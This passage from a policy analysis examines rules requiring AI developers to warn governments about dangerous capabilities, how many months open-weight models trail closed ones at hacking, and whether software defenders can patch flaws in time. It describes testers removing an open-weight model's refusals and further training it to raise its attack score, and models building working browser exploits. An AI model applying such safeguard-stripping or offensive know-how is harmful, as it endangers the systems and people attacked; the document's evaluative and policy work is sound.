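The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. In the earlier example, company B published its weights on 1 October, so it would have had to give the NSA its model by 10 September. Officials would have had only three weeks' warning, but otherwise they would have had none from B. Company A released its closed model on 1 April, so its deadline would have been 11 March, more than five weeks after it gave notice on 1 February. The bill's deadline is therefore a poor substitute for reporting as soon as a model crosses a threshold. A company that used a dangerous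 model only internally would never have to report it under this rule.

The most useful part of the bill for defenders may be a secure test-bed at the NSA. Operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that make their software could use it to see what a new model can do to their systems before the model is released to the public. This would show them specific flaws to fix, though many couldn't fix them in three weeks.

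The enforcement rules don't suit open-weight models well. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day that a model "controlled by" the offender is available without the NSA's advice. A developer could argue that it no longer controls copies on other people's computers. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A closed developer can quickly withdraw its model, but an open-weight developer can only delete its own download page.

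### Self-interest and small developers

Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so critics question his motives. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reports that Sacks and others accuse Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors, which Amodei denies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. The critics fear "regulatory capture", in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its largest companies.

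Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the rule is good, and the rule would bind Anthropic too. But the same test is harder for an open-weight developer to pass. If a closed model fails, its developer may be able to pass by adding a filter, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to change the model itself. This would give closed developers an advantage even if the testers were fair. That advantage also reflects a real difference in risk, so I would not expect any sensible rule to remove it.

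Much depends on who writes the tests. Shepard and Eastland describe a proposal, which Treasury secretary Bessent helped develop, for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. King & Spalding compare the idea to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Closed developers could easily dominate such a regulator. Warner's board would also include experts from AI companies, but they would serve alongside government officials and independent specialists.

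The cost to small developers is easier to manage, because legislators can exempt companies below a certain size. Warner's bill has no such exemption. It covers models based on what they can do, and almost any strong open-weight model "could be modified" to do something dangerous. A small company that adapts a downloaded model might therefore have to register it and wait three weeks.

An exemption based only on size would create a different gap, since a small company's weights are as easy to copy as a large one's. A better rule might exempt small companies from audits and paperwork but still require them to report a dangerous test result.

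The hardest objection is that the law has little power over foreign companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced abilities from sophisticated actors. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

### What the law already requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring notice. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

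Officials learn early from this notice that a model is large, but not whether it can break into a power grid. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer offering a large open-weight model to Europeans has to notify the Commission. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European business. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but Europeans who have already downloaded it would keep their copies. A developer might also forbid European use in its licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*,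 doubt that such terms are easy to enforce, noting that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on public reports and incident reports. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a report on a new model no later than its release, so officials are not guaranteed advance notice. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

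One clause in SB 53 does resemble a capability notice. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A summary could reveal a dangerous ability before release, but it could arrive nearly three months after the company discovered that ability. A company that publishes weights as soon as training ends might have nothing to report.

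New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state exempts foreign companies or open weights, though a state attorney general would struggle to collect penalties from a company in Beijing. Incident reporting also works poorly for downloaded models, because the developer usually can't see what people do with them.

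The computing thresholds may miss the developers that matter most here. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. By that rule, an open-weight model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion operations to train, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. That is just over the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of the threshold in the American laws.

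As with Biden's 2023 order, better algorithms widen this gap. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability tenfold in a year, which is within the range Barnett cites, a competitor could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ a year earlier.

### Bills in Congress

The main House bill has the same weakness. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it.

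The bill would apply much of California's approach nationwide. Developers would publish a risk report by the time they release a model and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Large developers would also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. The very largest would hire licensed outside assessors, who would report to the department at least every six months. Officials could learn of a dangerous ability from these reports, but the bill doesn't require companies to report one as soon as they find it.

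The bill can treat publishing the weights of a previously closed model as a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk report. Publishing weights also counts as deployment, so the bill's duties could apply on paper to a Chinese company whose model Americans download.

Other bills each focus on one tool. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make certain developers report incidents to the Commerce Department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create compulsory testing in the Energy Department for developers above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update.

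| Law or bill | Capability notice? | Incident reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly: notice of a large model within two weeks | Without undue delay | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Partly: regular summaries of internal risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
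| Warner's bill | Yes: access for the NSA 21 days before release | Voluntary | At least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Partly: regular summaries of internal risks | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

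Trahan is already rewriting her proposal. The original would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk reports, audits and incidents. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't agreed to the changes.

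Democrats won both chambers in November, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes most bills need to pass that chamber. Trump can also veto bills, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies some openings, because members of both parties support safety rules for the most advanced models.

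### Why an open-weight model may need a lower threshold

A law that covers every developer still has to define what counts as dangerous. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open-weight models, to account for what a skilled group could do with such a model by removing its safeguards and training it further.

Suppose officials set a threshold of 60 out of 100 on a hacking test, and a closed model scores 70 with its safeguards off. If testers attacking it through the company's service can't get it to score above 50, the model as deployed stays below the threshold.

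An open-weight model scores 45 as released, partly because it refuses some tasks. Testers remove the refusals and it scores 52. They then train it on examples of successful attacks and connect it to better tools, as a professional team could, and it scores 65. That puts it over the threshold of 60, even though it is the weaker of the two models. If this 20-point gap were typical, officials who had only as-released scores would need to set the threshold for open-weight models at 40.

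They couldn't safely use the same discount for every model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size. Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, can shrink the gap, but an attacker may still be able to supply the missing information in a prompt.

The threshold also depends on how well defended a country is. Tse and colleagues would weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and where people will run it against society's capacity to cope with the harm. If utilities had already fixed the flaws the open-weight model could exploit, officials might reasonably tolerate its 65 points. If not, the developer would have to restrict or stage the release under the framework, or suspend it if the model had crossed a "red line".

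But for capability notices, the closed model's 70 matters more than its 50 because it better predicts what a downloadable model will soon be able to do. A government could therefore apply the stricter test to both open-weight and closed models when deciding who must report, and consider safeguards only when deciding who may release.

Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" applies the stricter test to every developer, but the computing thresholds in Europe, California and New York are the same for open and closed models, so they don't account for what someone could do with the weights.

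### Notice between governments

A Chinese developer's first duties are to the Chinese government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules cover both open and closed models, but the rules do not focus mainly on dangerous capabilities. According to Tse and colleagues, a national standards committee has also issued non-binding guidance urging developers and open-source communities to warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

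China is stricter about ordinary software flaws. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. So if a Chinese model found a flaw in a Chinese company's router, the ministry would soon hear about it, but this rule wouldn't require anyone to report that the model was good at finding flaws.

Even a full report to Beijing would help American defenders only if Beijing passed it on. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a meeting in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

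Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one.

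The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month didn't settle this. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) didn't report what they would contain or when they would apply. Bessent gave a firmer result the same day, saying the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

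The channel as described is for incident reports. If a Chinese model caused a serious accident, Beijing might warn Washington, but nothing announced so far obliges either government to tell the other that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Sharing test methods would be a good start, because a warning is more useful if both sides measure danger the same way.

Each government has a reason to stay silent about hacking, since telling a rival what a model can break into also reveals what its owner could attack. Agreeing to share warnings about biology may be easier, because a pandemic that started with a downloaded model would threaten both countries. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons because it is in China's interest too. An agreement to report models that can help design pandemic viruses, before anyone publishes their weights, therefore seems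 more achievable than one that covers all dangerous capabilities.

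## How long open-weight models take to catch up

Notice, whether voluntary or compulsory, gives defenders more time if open-weight developers are slow to match the leaders. Most 2026 estimates of this lag are between four and seven months for hacking, the dangerous ability that testers have studied most. Estimates for general ability range from about three to eight months. The estimates differ partly because the lag varies between skills and partly because people measure it differently.

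### Counting the months

To measure a lag, a tester gives an open-weight model some tasks, finds the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counts the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on the tasks. For example, testers have matched GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, with closed models from four different months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the shortest lag, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines scores on several hard benchmarks.

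| Tester | Tasks | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking overall | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

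All these figures show how old the abilities of the best downloadable model are, but a government that has just received a notice wants to know how long the newest closed model will keep its lead.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI intended. Nobody can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up on this ability until one of them does the same.

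### AISI's study of hacking

AISI's July 2026 study is the most careful measurement of how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. Its first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of them needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight would usually need someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

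At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. The simulated network has about 20 machines. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5.

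On long attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek therefore lagged the best closed models by more than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 seems the right model to plan around, since an attacker can choose whichever open-weight model works best.

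AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it has the skill but loses track of a long job. The second problem would worry defenders more, because an attacker might fix it with better software around the model.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help a lot with a step that DeepSeek occasionally manages, but not with one that it can never manage.

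AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shortened. AISI calls this lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It usually starts later than a warning window, because a developer can give notice before anyone outside the company can use the model.

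AISI's results have three limitations. AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks had nobody defending them. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out by February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI says it can't predict from these results whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

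### Estimates from combined scores

Other estimates combine many tests into one scale. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind on its general index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the average at four months by May 2026. The gap in index points rose from about seven to eight, but Tech Jack Solutions reports a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the second figure, so the gap may not have grown.

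The length of the lag also depends on what counts as a match. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. The lag is eight months if the open-weight model must reach the closed model's score, as K2.6 did with GPT-5, but five months if a near miss like the one with Gemini 3 Pro counts. The margin of error on K2.6's score is wide enough to allow either answer.

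Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Some of these are AISI's tests, so the index isn't a fully independent check on AISI's study. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. In October 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on the index.

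Lyptus Research compared models by the length of hacking tasks they could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task the best models could complete was also doubling about every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best models could.

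The most recent estimate is among the shortest. In December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. When the model launched in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra and two other leading closed models scored 53.

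### Why the figures differ

Open-weight models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, whose questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks of general skills in spring 2026, they were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or on very similar ones.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert thinks that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed ones do, and that closed models are usually more reliable than open ones with similar scores. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark likewise noticed some brittleness in Kimi K3 despite its excellent scores.

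The private tests may exaggerate the lag somewhat. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those servers sometimes run a slightly faulty version of the model.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its hacking ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in hacking, whereas Epoch AI's two indexes suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Developers can widen the difference on purpose. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training, which left the model weaker at hacking than it could have been, even though it was close to the lead on a general index. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, but outsiders can't convert that score into a lag in months because they can't compare it with closed models' scores.

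Estimates of the lag also differ because they count back from different dates. US government testers put GLM-5.3, which came out in August, about four months behind the leading American models in hacking. In mid-October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, that means March or April. Four months before August is also April, so the two estimates may agree.

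This happens because the lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

Release dates also don't show how long a closed model existed inside the company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. Anthropic could have warned officials about the early version before any partner had access.

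Finally, developers can improve an open-weight model after its release. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which it announced about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Anyone with enough money, chips and skill could have downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and tried to improve it the same way in private. Few could match Z.AI, but a state might be able to.

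Better tools can help open-weight models catch up without any training. A "harness" is the software that lets a model run commands, check the results and try again. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding harder bugs, but that a good harness removed most of the difference. Good tools help closed models too. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that in a test by the security company Graphistry, the open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Opus with Graphistry's own harness solved 35.

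So a lag based on release-day scores is probably too long for a well-equipped attacker.

### Has anyone matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is a good test of the lag because it was such a large jump. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models' hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level around November 2026. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would have reached that level between March and June 2027.

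GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview much sooner. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and released the weights after a two-week delay. The release came less than five months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored within two percentage points of Mythos Preview.

Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly higher than the newer Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models are close to the highest possible score on CyberGym, which would mean the test can no longer show which of them is better.

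ExploitBench leaves more room to distinguish between strong models. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, close to the 57% that CAISI recorded for an early version of Mythos. But the version that partners received in April was stronger. Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, and Anthropic describes it as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, so the April version probably scored well above GLM-5.3.

On long attacks the gap is clearer:

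| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average progress | 22 of 32 steps | 17 (Kimi K3) |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | 3 in 10 attempts | 1 in 10 (Kimi K3) |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 29.2% of runs | One or more solved (Kimi K3); none solved (GLM-5.2) |

The first two figures for Mythos Preview come from AISI's April test, summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A later version completed the attack six times in ten, according to TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. So in July, Kimi K3 was still behind the weaker version of Mythos Preview, a model then three months old.

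CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack across several systems. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began solving some scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model Irregular saw solve one. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. If those 13 scenarios are from CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3's average success rate is at most 23%, which is below Mythos Preview's.

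Newer open-weight models may be closer to catching up. In November the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, completed 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a *WIRED* report. On the harder network, where the models had to get from one company into another, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. The OpenAI model is much newer than Mythos Preview, so these results suggest, but don't prove, that DeepSeek matches Mythos Preview.

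An open-weight model took less than five months to nearly match Mythos Preview at attacking single flaws. By early December, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had clearly matched it at long attacks on whole networks.

The first of these abilities is dangerous by itself. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It built working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

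### Biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology, where governments may need the most time. AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities, and no one seems to have made a comparable estimate in months for biological weapons. SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 included biology, but it found a lag of a few months in overall capability, which doesn't measure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

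The lag looks short when measured by general scores. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out Opus 4 giving significant help with such weapons. Two months later, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B had a higher general score than Opus 4 in Epoch AI's data. If general ability were a reliable guide to this risk, people could have downloaded a model that raised the same concern in the summer of 2025.

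The lag in maths and coding probably isn't a reliable guide to the lag in biology. A developer can leave virology out of the training data, and a model can be good at maths and coding without knowing how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. But a government can't assume that the lag is longer in biology than in hacking, and work on a vaccine or on DNA screening could easily take longer than four to seven months.

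### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag has shortened over several years. Open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, well over a year after its release, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Since then the trend has been unclear. AISI found a shorter lag in hacking in 2026 than in 2025, but Epoch AI's general index showed a slightly longer one. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in general ability, but in the summer it estimated that GLM-5.2 was only six months behind.

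These changes are small compared with the differences between tests, and each depends on a few models, so the lag can seem to shrink sharply after one strong release and grow during a few months without one. The lag in hacking has probably shortened since 2025, but that doesn't mean it will soon reach zero.

In mid-2026, Lambert wrote that he expected the leading closed models to pull ahead again. He thought their developers would learn from customers' work with the models, while Chinese open-weight companies might struggle to raise money, which would show in their models three to nine months later. He didn't expect limits on distillation to decide the outcome. Soon afterwards, he acknowledged in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that K3 would bring open models closer to the leaders than at any time since R1.

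A government might plan for a lag of four months for attacks on single flaws and six or seven months for long attacks on networks, plus any extra time an early notice provides. It should also prepare for a much shorter lag in some cases.

### If an open-weight model gets there first

Open-weight models lag only if a closed model reaches the threshold first. That is still likely for the hardest attacks, but not guaranteed for every skill. An open-weight model can be months behind on average and still lead in one narrow field, especially if its developer trains it heavily there. GLM-5.3's small lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym shows how this could happen, though it doesn't prove that it has, because scores on that test are already so close to the maximum.

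In that case, no closed developer would have a dangerous model to report, and defenders wouldn't have had earlier access to an equally capable model. The warning would have to come from the open-weight developer or from someone who tested the model before its weights were released.

Either could be very short. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 only four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. If they had found that K3 was the most dangerous hacking model in the world, defenders would have had four days to act. Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.3 gave defenders two weeks.

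According to The Indian Express, Moonshot has since said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. If every open-weight developer kept to this, closed models would always cross a hacking threshold first, and notices about them would remain useful forecasts of what open-weight models might later do.

But Moonshot can only compare its models with closed models it knows about. If an American company keeps its strongest model private, Moonshot may wrongly think that it is the first to have some ability and hold back a model unnecessarily. Its aim also sets no waiting period, so Moonshot could honour it and still publish an equal model the day after a closed one came out.

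## Whether defences can be ready in time

A catch-up lag of four to seven months, the range AISI found for hacking, is enough for some defensive jobs and far too short for others. A simple time budget helps to sort them:

- Warning window = notice given before release + catch-up lag
- Time needed = assessing the report + building the defence + getting it installed
- Slack = warning window − time needed

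Positive slack means that defenders finish their work before anyone, including attackers, can download an equal model, and negative slack means that they don't.

A developer might give the government 30 days' notice, the most that the June executive order provides for. Defenders would then have about five months if open-weight models lag by four months, and about eight if they lag by seven. If defenders need one month to assess the report, two to build a fix and three to install it, they would finish about a month late in the first case and two months early in the second.

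Without the 30 days' notice, defenders would have finished two months late with the shorter lag or one month early with the longer one, so in this example the notice doesn't change whether they finish in time. Most of their time comes from the lag before open-weight models catch up, which they get anyway if somebody tells them at release what the model can do. If the developer had reported three months before release, defenders would have finished a month early even with the shorter lag.

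If an open-weight developer reaches the ability first and publishes without warning, defenders have no time to prepare, and the same job finishes six months late. A two-week delay like Z.AI's with GLM-5.3 would reduce that to five and a half months.

Officials can complete the first stage fairly quickly. AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it. But only a small staff is available for more thorough work. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, CAISI had fewer than 200 people and had completed just over 40 evaluations since 2024. That is roughly one every two or three weeks.

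Deciding what to do also takes time. Cooley notes that the June order gave CISA 30 days just to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts that the government's interventions that summer included a two-week staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models. A month seems a reasonable time to allow for assessment, but it would use up a 30-day notice before anyone had fixed anything.

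### Mythos Preview and software flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven organisations that got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said it did this because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and less careful developers might soon have something similar. It was also discussing these abilities with US officials.

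Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In under five months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at attacking single flaws, so anyone who planned around that forecast had less time than they thought.

Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Some companies fixed their own code quickly. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed about 570 flaws in July, 620 in August and 972 in September (Schneier, 2026). Notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos (Epoch AI, 2026). We can't tell from these totals how many of the flaws Mythos found, because other AI tools were also improving.

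Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws of every severity on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
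| Anthropic reported it to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported it without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. That share should rise, because many of the reports were probably recent and some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong. But even if every patch fixed a reviewed flaw, maintainers had patched only about a third of the reviewed flaws.

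The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026) explains the difference in *Glasswing*. Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while the total of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report of the flaw. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, so outsiders can't judge the whole project from either figure.

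A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who receives ten and handles them one at a time needs 20 weeks, nearly all of a five-month window. Some projects face queues like this. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). The maintainer of the file-copying tool rclone said on Hacker News that the project got about 20 reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer (Willison, 2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

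Bad reports add to maintainers' backlog. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as low severity. Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen's own much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports. But checking is slow, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace.

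IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a project to repair open-source software. It had fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). That is useful progress, but far more flaws remain unfixed.

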